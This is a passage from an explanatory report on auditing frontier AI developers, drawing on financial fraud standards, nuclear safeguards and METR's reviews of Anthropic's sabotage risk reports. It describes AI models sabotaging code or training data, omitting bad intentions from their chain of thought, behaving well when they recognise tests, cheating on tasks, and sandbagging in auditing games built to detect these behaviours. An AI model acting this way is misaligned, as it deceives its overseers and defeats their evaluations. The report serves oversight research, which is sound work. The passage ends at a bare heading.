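Staff who do not feel accused tell an auditor more. An AI developer's engineers know which test they ran in a hurry and which result surprised them, which an outsider may not know to ask about. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic privately told the reviewers that one of its experiments on the model Claude Opus 4.6 had methodological flaws, and that an automated scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Anthropic would have had little reason to mention either problem if it had expected METR to treat every flaw as evidence of guilt. The drawback is that a cooperating company also decides what to volunteer.

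Presuming honesty also makes an audit much less work. In the earlier example of the cyber test records, an auditor needed about 16 times as many checks to catch one falsified record in 1,000 as to catch honest errors in 5% of records. Auditors can already do audits that presume honesty, since Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in AI. A regulator who insisted on ruling out deception would get no audits for now, and would miss the careless mistakes that a simpler audit catches.

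The remaining argument is that other people are better placed to deal with liars. Unlike a private auditor, prosecutors can seize documents and compel testimony, and employees who know about a fraud can report it. The auditor helps by getting the company's claims on record, because a signed statement that turns out to be false is evidence against whoever signed it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report faces up to 20 years in prison. AI developers face milder penalties. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

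### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors and their standard-setters have developed this approach most fully. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt. One of them, ISAE 3000, covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as a company's compliance with a law or its own policy. This makes it the nearest existing model for auditing an AI developer's safety claims.

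ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, which differ in how much engagement risk the auditor can accept. Engagement risk is the risk that the auditor reaches a favourable conclusion about a claim that is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk, but must still do enough for the result to be meaningful to its users.

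The wording of the auditor's conclusion depends on the level of assurance. Suppose a developer claims that it tested its latest model for cyberattack capability as its safety policy requires. With reasonable assurance, the auditor looks for evidence of compliance and, if it finds enough, writes that "in our opinion" the developer complied with the policy in all material respects. With limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and compares the answers with the documents. If it finds no sign of a breach, it writes only that, based on the work performed, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the developer failed to comply.

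If an auditor giving limited assurance finds something that suggests the claim may be materially wrong, they must investigate until they can reach a conclusion. Their report must also summarise the work they did, because limited assurance covers everything from slightly more than a token check to slightly less than reasonable assurance. The IAASB gives no percentage for either limited or reasonable assurance.

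The sample AAL-1 conclusion from Brundage and colleagues begins "we found no evidence", the same negative form used in limited assurance. But their scale extends further than the accountants' scale. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, and an auditor can give it in good faith about skillfully forged records.

### What auditors undertake to do about fraud

Under the IAASB's ISA 240 and the PCAOB's AS 2401, financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Both standards distinguish fraud from error by whether the misstatement was intentional. They also recognise two kinds of fraud: false reporting, which deceives the readers of the accounts, and theft of the company's assets.

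An auditor cannot promise to find every material fraud. Under AS 2401, even a properly planned and performed audit may miss one, because the auditor may unknowingly rely on false evidence that looks valid. Under ISA 240, the risk of missing a fraud is greater when managers commit it than when ordinary employees do. Managers can order staff to make false entries and can override the controls that would stop other employees. An AI developer's managers have similar power over test records.

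The standard-setters respond by requiring auditors to be suspicious at particular points. Members of the audit team must discuss how the company could commit fraud. Even if they trust the managers, they must test accounting entries for signs of manipulation, look for bias in managers' estimates and examine unusual transactions. Because managers are often under pressure to report growth, ISA 240 also requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how the company records revenue, unless they can justify not doing so.

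AI auditors could adopt this idea without the cost of a full fraud investigation. The equivalent of revenue would be the results that determine whether a developer may release a model or must first add expensive safeguards. An auditor could accept the company's word on most matters but always obtain direct evidence for those results.

The IAASB published a revised ISA 240 in 2025, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It strengthens the requirements on scepticism, and auditors of listed companies will have to report on the fraud-related matters that needed most of their attention. But it keeps the principle that a sound audit can fail to uncover a well-hidden fraud.

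That principle is fair to auditors, who cannot guarantee what they don't control, but it also makes their failures hard to judge. When a fraud emerges after a clean report, outsiders cannot tell from the report whether the auditor was careless or the fraud was too well hidden for a reasonable audit to find.

### How frauds come to light

If auditors rely on other people to catch liars, it matters how often those people succeed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. According to the accounting firm PBMares (2026), investigators closed all of them between January 2024 and September 2025.

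Tips brought 43% of the frauds to light. Employees supplied 55% of the tips and customers 21%. Internal auditors, who work for the company, found 15% of the frauds, managers reviewing their staff's work found 13%, and external auditors found about 2%. Since 83% of the victims had external audits of their accounts when the fraud took place, external auditors were the first to notice it in only about one in 40 audited organisations.

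Most of these frauds were not the kind that external auditors look for, so the record is not as poor as it looks. The survey covers people who cheat their own employers, for example by submitting false expense claims, and only about 6% of the cases involved falsified financial statements. Many thefts were also too small to be material in a large company's accounts. The frauds that external auditors did find tended to be larger, with a median loss of $334,000 in ACFE's breakdown, compared with $138,000 for those found through tips.

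An earlier study is closer to the case of a company that deceives outsiders. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and credited auditors with revealing about one in ten. That is several times the ACFE figure, but employees, journalists, regulators and others still revealed most of the cases.

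Fraudsters tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of the ACFE's cases. They created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%. Destroying or withholding documents was less common, at 19% for paper and 17% for electronic files. Forgery may be over-represented, because a forged invoice stays in the files for somebody to find, while a fraudster who removes the only incriminating document may never appear in the survey.

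The survey also compares victims with and without particular safeguards. Victims with external audits lost a median of $100,000 and the frauds against them lasted 12 months, compared with $150,000 and 15 months for victims without them. The gap was wider for surprise audits, at $74,000 and 8 months compared with $149,000 and 16 months. These are only associations. Among victims with at least 100 employees, 91% had external audits, compared with 51% of smaller ones, and the larger organisations were also much more likely to have hotlines and internal auditors, any of which could have shortened the frauds.

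None of these figures can measure deterrence, because the data don't include frauds that people decided not to attempt. If external audits prevented half of all frauds and revealed none of the rest, they would account for 0% of cases in a table of detection methods. The data also omit undetected frauds, so the 43% for tips is a share of detected frauds only.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates how much corporate fraud goes undetected. It uses the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's former clients then got new auditors and came under intense scrutiny, so frauds already under way at those companies became more likely to surface. Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the chance of detection in normal times and *D* the chance of detection under the extra scrutiny. If fraud was equally common among Andersen's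 clients and other companies, the share caught is *fD* among Andersen's clients and *fd* among the others. Dividing the second by the first cancels *f* and leaves *d*/*D*.

The ratio *d*/*D* came out at about one third. Since *D* cannot exceed 1, the normal chance of detection *d* is at most about one third, so at least two thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. The paper's estimate is that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The result depends on Andersen's clients being typical. If they had committed more fraud than other companies, the ratio would be too low and the estimated share of undetected fraud too high.

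American law requires all these companies to have their accounts audited, so most of the fraud stayed hidden despite audits, whistleblowers and prosecutors. If auditors reveal about a tenth of the frauds that surface, and a third of all frauds surface, then auditors reveal roughly 3% of all frauds. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two samples. It also doesn't show how much fraud there would be if nobody audited these companies, which a regulator would need to know before calling the audits useless.

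The findings weaken the argument that courts and penalties can be left to deal with liars. For a company that weighs only money, lying is profitable if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If that chance is one in three, the penalty must be more than three times the gain to deter the lie. A maximum fine of $1 million would therefore, by itself, deter only lies worth less than about $333,000, and the timely release of a frontier model is worth far more than that. Developers have other reasons to be truthful, including lawsuits, lost customers and staff resignations, but nobody has measured how often deception by an AI developer is discovered.

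Internal auditors are a partial remedy. They found far more of the frauds in the ACFE's data than external auditors did. Gomez, Buick and colleagues propose them for AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). The team would report directly to the board, have unrestricted access in principle to the company's information, and cover security and governance as well as models. This should help a board that wants to know what its staff are hiding, but it does much less for outsiders if the board or the chief executive is involved in the deception.

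### METR's review of October 2025

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is a detailed example of an AI audit that presumes honesty. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means autonomous actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as planting flaws in the company's code or poisoning the training data of future models. METR reviewed the argument in the early AAL-1 work mentioned above.

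According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the work began on 20 August and took about ten weeks. METR saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review of it, sample data from tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that the model did not cross one of its capability thresholds. METR could also use its own earlier measurements of the models and talk to Apollo Research about tests of an early version of Opus 4.

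METR then gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked the company to confirm or deny each. They included that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a relevant capability, that no stage of training had shown the model deliberately underperforming, and that the company had not withheld any other essential information. Accountants call such confirmations representations. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and arranged to interview staff who had not seen them. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistency.

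In one of its answers, Anthropic indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its written reasoning less useful for monitoring. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A follow-up question was enough because Anthropic was willing to look again. A company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer, and METR had no independent way to check it.

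METR took other claims on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for Opus 4 over an earlier model. These estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable. METR also relied solely on Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a breach of the company's safety policy related to sabotage risk. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

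METR agreed that the risk was very low, and was more critical of Anthropic's reasoning than of its candour. It thought, for instance, that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without writing them down, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic dealt with many objections before publication, and the number of significant issues fell from six to three. METR's reviewers were quite suspicious of the model but much less suspicious of the company. Because the evidence about the model came largely through the company, this approach only works if the company is honest.

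### The reviews of 2026

METR's next review, published in March (METR, 2026), covered the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR again saw the unredacted text, including five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review mentions neither a checklist nor staff interviews. METR dropped three objections because of what Anthropic told it in private. In one case, METR wanted the report to state how badly the model did on a test of rare, deliberate failures, but withdrew the objection when Anthropic confirmed that the performance was low. Readers can see that METR was satisfied but cannot examine the evidence.

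METR also used evidence from its own tests of how long a task the models could complete. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, though the conditions and the methods for spotting cheating differed. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

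The third review, of May 2026, shows that an auditor can presume honesty and still reject a company's argument. It covered the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five first gave answers implying a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

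METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) noted that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey's most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so 16 such answers would have been compatible with a substantial risk. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Because the mistake favoured the company and occurred in a result that supported its main conclusion, an auditor following the logic of ISA 240 would have asked for the original messages.

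METR (2026) would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

| | METR, October 2025 | METR, March 2026 | METR, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reviewed | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 |
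| Time from first material to final draft | About ten weeks | About three weeks | About seven weeks |
| Main private evidence | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Internal review, some monitoring results, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups |
| Staff interviews | One | None mentioned | None mentioned |
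| Conclusion on risk | Agreed | Agreed, with weak supporting claims | Agreed, but only with outside evidence |

Access did not clearly grow over these three reviews. METR asked more questions in 2026 and got useful answers, but neither later review records an attempt to check the company's statements against what individual employees knew. Anthropic also held a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, which it did not use. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove sensitive information but not block a review. As long as a company can veto publication, readers cannot know whether it has suppressed an unfavourable review.

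Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's board, can now demand an outside audit of these reports. The trust had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

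## The case for auditing that assumes the company may cheat

An audit like METR's can correct an honest company's mistakes, but a relying party learns little from it about a company prepared to lie. Some researchers think this limitation is unacceptable when a wrong conclusion could contribute to a catastrophe, or when the relying party is the company's rival. In those cases the audit matters most if the company is dishonest, which is when an audit like METR's fails.

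An auditor can plan for cheating without believing that the company cheats. For each piece of evidence, the auditor asks whether a dishonest company could also have produced it. A signed statement fails this test because a dishonest company could sign the same statement.

### The opponent that the auditor plans for

Researchers have developed this view most fully for treaties between states. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) borrow from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary", a party that follows the checking procedure only where it might get caught evading it. They imagine states that want to prove their compliance to each other but also look for ways around the checks.

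They also make four pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency; better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can achieve; militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work; and a future treaty might have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions.

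*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that aims to give governments high confidence that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Inspectors would compare traces left on the chips with records of each run, and would monitor chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

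States need such confidence because each may be willing to accept limits only if its rivals do. Harack and colleagues point out that negotiators took decades to solve the problem of verification before states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. If states come to see AI as decisive for military power, they will probably demand checks at least as strict as those for chemical weapons.

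A company is in some ways a weaker opponent for an auditor than a state is. It has no intelligence service, courts can order it to hand over documents, and its staff can resign and talk to journalists. But a government that regards an AI developer as a national asset might help it cheat.

Some of the people who hold this view also proposed the four levels. Harack and Trager co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Brundage co-wrote both the report by Harack and colleagues and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

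### Making the cheat defeat every check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The inspector must confirm that declared uses of large-scale computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

They propose six layers of evidence for these tasks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, once complete, should be able to verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

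Suppose a violation has a 50% chance of escaping each of three checks. If the checks fail independently, it has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of escaping all three, so the inspector catches it 87.5% of the time. But if all three checks rely on the same log, a company can defeat all three by falsifying it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest running two hardware-based schemes in parallel, each with a different "root of trust", the component that everyone has to take as genuine.

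Extra checks on one route to cheating do not make the others easier to detect. If an inspector would catch a forbidden training run in a known data centre 87.5% of the time but would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a rational cheat would build the hidden one, and the inspector's chance of success would be 20%. Baker and colleagues make this point about the weakest route, and add that a cheat could also combine several small violations.

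According to a mid-2025 paper that describes six layers of checks, the staff-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but cheats could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers had made substantial progress. The staff-based layers are not fully independent, because if only a small, loyal team knows about a violation and stays silent, both the interviews and the whistleblower programme fail.

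### How nuclear inspectors came to look for undeclared material

The main precedent for this kind of verification is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards.

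For the first two decades, inspectors concentrated on correctness, meaning whether the material a state had declared was in the places and amounts it reported. They counted and measured the material, compared the results with the state's accounts, and used seals and cameras to detect interference between visits. The agreements covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but inspectors did little to search for undeclared material.

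Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha to check the declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspectors had been largely right about the declared material, but anyone who concluded that Iraq had no weapons programme made what Brundage and colleagues would call an abstraction error.

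The IAEA then began to check for completeness, meaning that a state has declared everything it should. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency started Programme 93+2 in 1993 to improve its checks on both correctness and completeness. Its existing powers allowed some of the new measures, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. Others required new legal authority, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that adopts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines, and gives inspectors access to more places.

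Each state has to adopt the protocol for itself. By about 2021, thirty years after the discovery in Iraq, it was in force in 136 states, according to an IAEA leaflet. That was more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements, but a substantial minority still had not adopted it.

If a state has both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol, the IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, as it first did in 1999. The conclusion is worded positively, but it depends on finding "no indications" of diversion or undeclared activity, much like an accountant's limited assurance. Its value therefore depends on how well the inspectors searched.

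The search uses three streams of information: the state's own reports, the data inspectors collect, and other material such as news reports, trade data and information from other governments (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Analysts compare the streams, so a state that files a false report has to keep it consistent with evidence it does not control.

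Inspectors can draw only limited conclusions when their inspection rights are limited. Nuclear Engineering International reports in *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the IAEA's conclusions for that year covered only the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those five include the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based, so the IAEA has never tested its comprehensive system on the two countries that an AI treaty would most need to cover. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. Harack and colleagues credit new verification methods with helping to make that treaty possible.

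### A quantity, a time and a probability

No inspector can be sure of detecting the loss of every gram of uranium. The IAEA asked an advisory group to quantify its general aim of timely detection, and the group submitted its estimates in 1977, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The resulting goals specify how much missing material inspectors must detect, how soon, with what probability, and with how many false alarms.

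The amount is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material with which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The deadline takes into account the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives these figures for states for which the IAEA has not drawn the broader conclusion.

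| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The first row has a gap, because a state that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could finish the metal parts before the month was over. It would still have to assemble a weapon. The quantities and conversion times were the same in the 2022 edition.

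In 2001 the IAEA planned its material accounting for a detection probability of 90% where it wanted a high level and 20% where it accepted a low one. It usually limited the false alarm probability to 5% or less.

To see how the quantity makes sampling practical, suppose a store holds 100 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wants 8 kg can empty eight of them. An inspector who opens 25 containers at random has a 91% chance of finding at least one empty, and one who opens three has a 22% chance. If the state instead took 80 grams from every container, an inspector could detect the loss in any of them, but only with instruments that can measure a loss that small.

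The sampling works because the state must take a substantial amount from somewhere. But a cheat had to change only one record in 1,000 in the AI developer's test archive.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Stealing or secretly copying an AI model leaves the original weights in place, whereas stealing plutonium reduces the stock. An auditor who verifies the original weights therefore learns nothing about how many copies exist or whether someone has removed the safeguards from one of them.

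AI auditing also has no reliable counterpart to conversion times. The IAEA can plan monthly or yearly inspections because physical processing takes days or months. An AI company can change the software around a model in seconds. For example, it can turn off a filter and turn it back on before an inspector arrives.

AI also has no equivalent of fissile material, which every nuclear weapon needs and few other products use. Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's verification tools for possible use in AI and noted that many depend on measuring nuclear material. The nearest AI counterpart is specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Krawec suggests that developers could file inventories of their data centre hardware, but rates the feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to require this.

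Even with perfect inventories, inspectors of AI would have no stable equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear inspections. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1977, but better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to produce a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a limit set today would be eight times too high in three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

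Baker and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by covering only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. This would include the training and mass deployment of frontier models, but not necessarily a stolen copy running on a few machines. They acknowledge that small-scale use of a frontier model might also be dangerous.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is therefore more useful for large training runs than for finished models. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That is plausible for AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips, which was his particular focus, but it offers little reassurance about model weights that have already been taken off the developer's premises.

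### How much detection it takes to deter

Auditors can prevent cheating without detecting all of it, provided that a company expects to lose more from being caught than it would gain by escaping. Suppose a company gains *G* if it cheats unseen and loses *L* if the auditor catches it. If the detection probability is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

A company that cares only about this expected gain has no reason to cheat when the result is zero or less, which means that

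*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 400, a detection probability of 20% is enough. If both are 100, it must be 50%. *L* is the net loss, after counting anything the company keeps. A company that keeps a gain of 100 but pays a fine of 500 has a net loss of 400, so the required probability is again 20%.

Higher penalties can therefore replace some of the auditor's work. In the archive with one falsified record in 1,000, an auditor who recognises the forgery on sight needs the following number of checks.

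| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught | Detection probability needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 80% | 800 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 500 |
| 100 | 400 | 20% | 200 |
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 100 |

Raising the penalty from 100 to 400 reduces the number of checks needed by 300, but raising it again to 900 reduces it by only another 100. These checks cannot reveal records that the company has removed, so an auditor who wants to use deterrence also needs a way to detect omissions.

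The penalty is also limited by what the company owns, and a government that depends on the company's AI models may be unwilling to ruin it. The legal maximum may be far too low. A company that could keep the profits of an early release would gain from lying even if it were certain to pay California's maximum of $1 million.

False alarms limit penalties in another way. Let *a* be the probability that an honest company is wrongly punished. Honesty then has an expected cost of *aL*, and the condition becomes

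*p* ≥ (*G* + *aL*)/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* at 100, *L* at 400 and *a* at 5%, the required detection probability rises from 20% to 24%. The required probability stays above *a* however large the penalty, as long as *a* is less than one. If an audit accuses honest companies as often as dishonest ones, increasing the penalty does not make honesty more profitable than cheating. The IAEA investigates alarms before drawing conclusions, and an AI auditor would need to do the same before anyone imposed a heavy penalty.

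In these formulas, *p* is the probability of punishment, which is lower than the auditor's chance of noticing a violation. If the auditor notices half of all violations and the regulator acts on 40% of those, *p* is 20%. The company also acts on its own estimate of *p*, which outsiders cannot observe. The IAEA expects better detection to deter more but calls the amount of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

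The calculation counts only the company's gains and losses. If a violation could help cause a catastrophe, punishing the company afterwards would not undo the harm. Executives who expect to leave before anyone discovers the violation may also ignore the penalty. The auditor must therefore detect such violations early enough for someone to stop them, which is why the IAEA sets a deadline for detection as well as a probability.

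### Whether suspicion would prevent audits altogether

A company that expects to be treated as a suspect may refuse the audit or send every question to its lawyers. The auditor would then lose voluntary disclosures like Anthropic's admission of a flawed experiment, which helped METR. When a developer is mostly honest but sometimes careless, a suspicious auditor could find fewer problems than a friendly one.

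States have resisted inspection for a related reason, which is that the information that proves compliance may also help an enemy. Harack and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. Concern about exposing the biotechnology industry's trade secrets helped prevent a verification protocol for biological weapons. An AI developer has similar reasons to protect its weights and training methods, even if it has broken no rules.

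Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. But a regulator who required at least AAL-4 would have to wait until these tools were ready, and developers would release many models in the meantime.

The objection about cooperation is weaker when the same rules apply to everyone. The IAEA developed its standard inspection criteria on the premise that it could not rule out any state's ability to turn diverted material into a weapon. Its analysts work out how a state might obtain weapons material without judging whether the state intends to. An older IAEA booklet says that deterrence is relevant in very few cases, if any, so the agency could plan for cheating while expecting most states to comply. An AI auditor could likewise demand the same evidence from every frontier developer without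 singling any of them out for suspicion.

The objection about delay is stronger. Baker's answer is to begin with an incomplete system, but with the legal powers and precedents already in place, so that officials can close the gaps quickly once there is political will. For an AI company, this could mean a contract that starts with document reviews and staff interviews but gives the auditor the right to inspect computing records if specified warning signs appear. That right should be agreed at the start because adding it later can take years. After the discovery in Iraq, it took six years to agree on the IAEA's Additional Protocol, and many states then took much longer to adopt it.

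The IAEA relaxes some inspections after it has concluded that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful activities. AI auditors could similarly reward developers with fewer routine checks after several years of complete and consistent evidence. They would have to keep some checks unpredictable, because a developer that planned to cheat could behave well until the inspections became lighter.

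Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear verification. That would discourage a developer from using secrecy as an excuse, but only if it had already accepted a duty to be audited, because otherwise it could decline the audit without breaking any rule.

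## Whether deeper access finds what shallow access misses

A right to inspect model weights or computing records is worth negotiating only if auditors find more when they use it. The four assurance levels are based on the assumption that they do. Since 2025 researchers have tested parts of this assumption by planting faults in AI models and asking auditors to find them. Deeper access helped the auditors in some tests, but in others it made no difference or hindered them.

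### The dispute over black-box access

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit, reasoning mainly from what each kind of access lets an auditor do. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs might trigger a fault, whereas one with gradients can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer. Activations may also contain evidence of knowledge that does not appear in the model's outputs.

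*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum and adds that such access avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open which contexts require an auditor to have more.

In principle, deeper access cannot make an audit worse, because an auditor with the weights can still do everything an auditor with an API can do. But auditors have limited time, and studying the activations leaves less of it for questioning the model. Experiments are needed to determine whether the available tools are good enough to justify that tradeoff.

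### Teams that searched for planted faults

In an auditing game, one group plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams different access to a model they had trained to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

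The game was early evidence that skilled people can find such an objective, but weak evidence about the value of access. If one of the four teams had failed for reasons unrelated to access, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The game also included no models that looked suspicious but lacked such an objective, so it could not measure how often the teams would have wrongly accused one.

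*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. It also gave some of the models harmless odd habits as a distraction. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each of the other three models.

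In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' weights, but could not train the models or use gradients. It relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether a model's score jumped. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models of sandbagging, each with more than 90% confidence, and the only model it declared fit for release was sandbagging. One of the innocent models was in effect a copy of the small model the team had been given as a trusted reference.

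Tossing a coin for each model would do this badly about 19% of the time, so the result does not prove that the methods were worse than guessing. But it gives no sign that they helped. The auditors had done better in an easier trial game. In 40 person-hours of work with transcripts and prompts, they caught one of two sandbaggers, grew somewhat suspicious of the other, and cleared all three models that were not sandbagging.

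The blue team had useful evidence from inside the models. It had trained probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, and their scores were clearly raised on the sandbagger that the team cleared. But the probes also gave false alarms on other models, and the team gave them little weight because it could not tell which readings to believe.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. The team fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution to a test task and measured how much its score on that test improved. A large jump suggests that the model already had the ability. This method exposed the sandbagger the team had missed and helped clear one innocent model. The team still accused the other two innocent models, and it lowered its estimate that the second sandbagger was sandbagging from 93% to 49%, which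 counted as a miss. It ran out of time to try the method on the one task where that model underperformed, and a later check found that the method would have raised the model's score by 35 percentage points.

The final tally was two out of five models. The second phase added both time and access, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the small improvement.

Fine-tuning looks more useful for measuring what a model can do than for showing whether it was hiding anything. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it also raised the scores of some models that were not sandbagging, by 10 points in one case, so a higher score is poor evidence of sandbagging. To check a claim such as "the model cannot help with a novel cyberattack", the auditor needs the restored score, whatever the reason for the earlier one. Taylor and colleagues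 therefore recommend that developers use this training to remove possible sandbagging. Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors get full white-box access only at AAL-3, so an AAL-2 auditor might have to ask the company to do the training.

### Automated auditors

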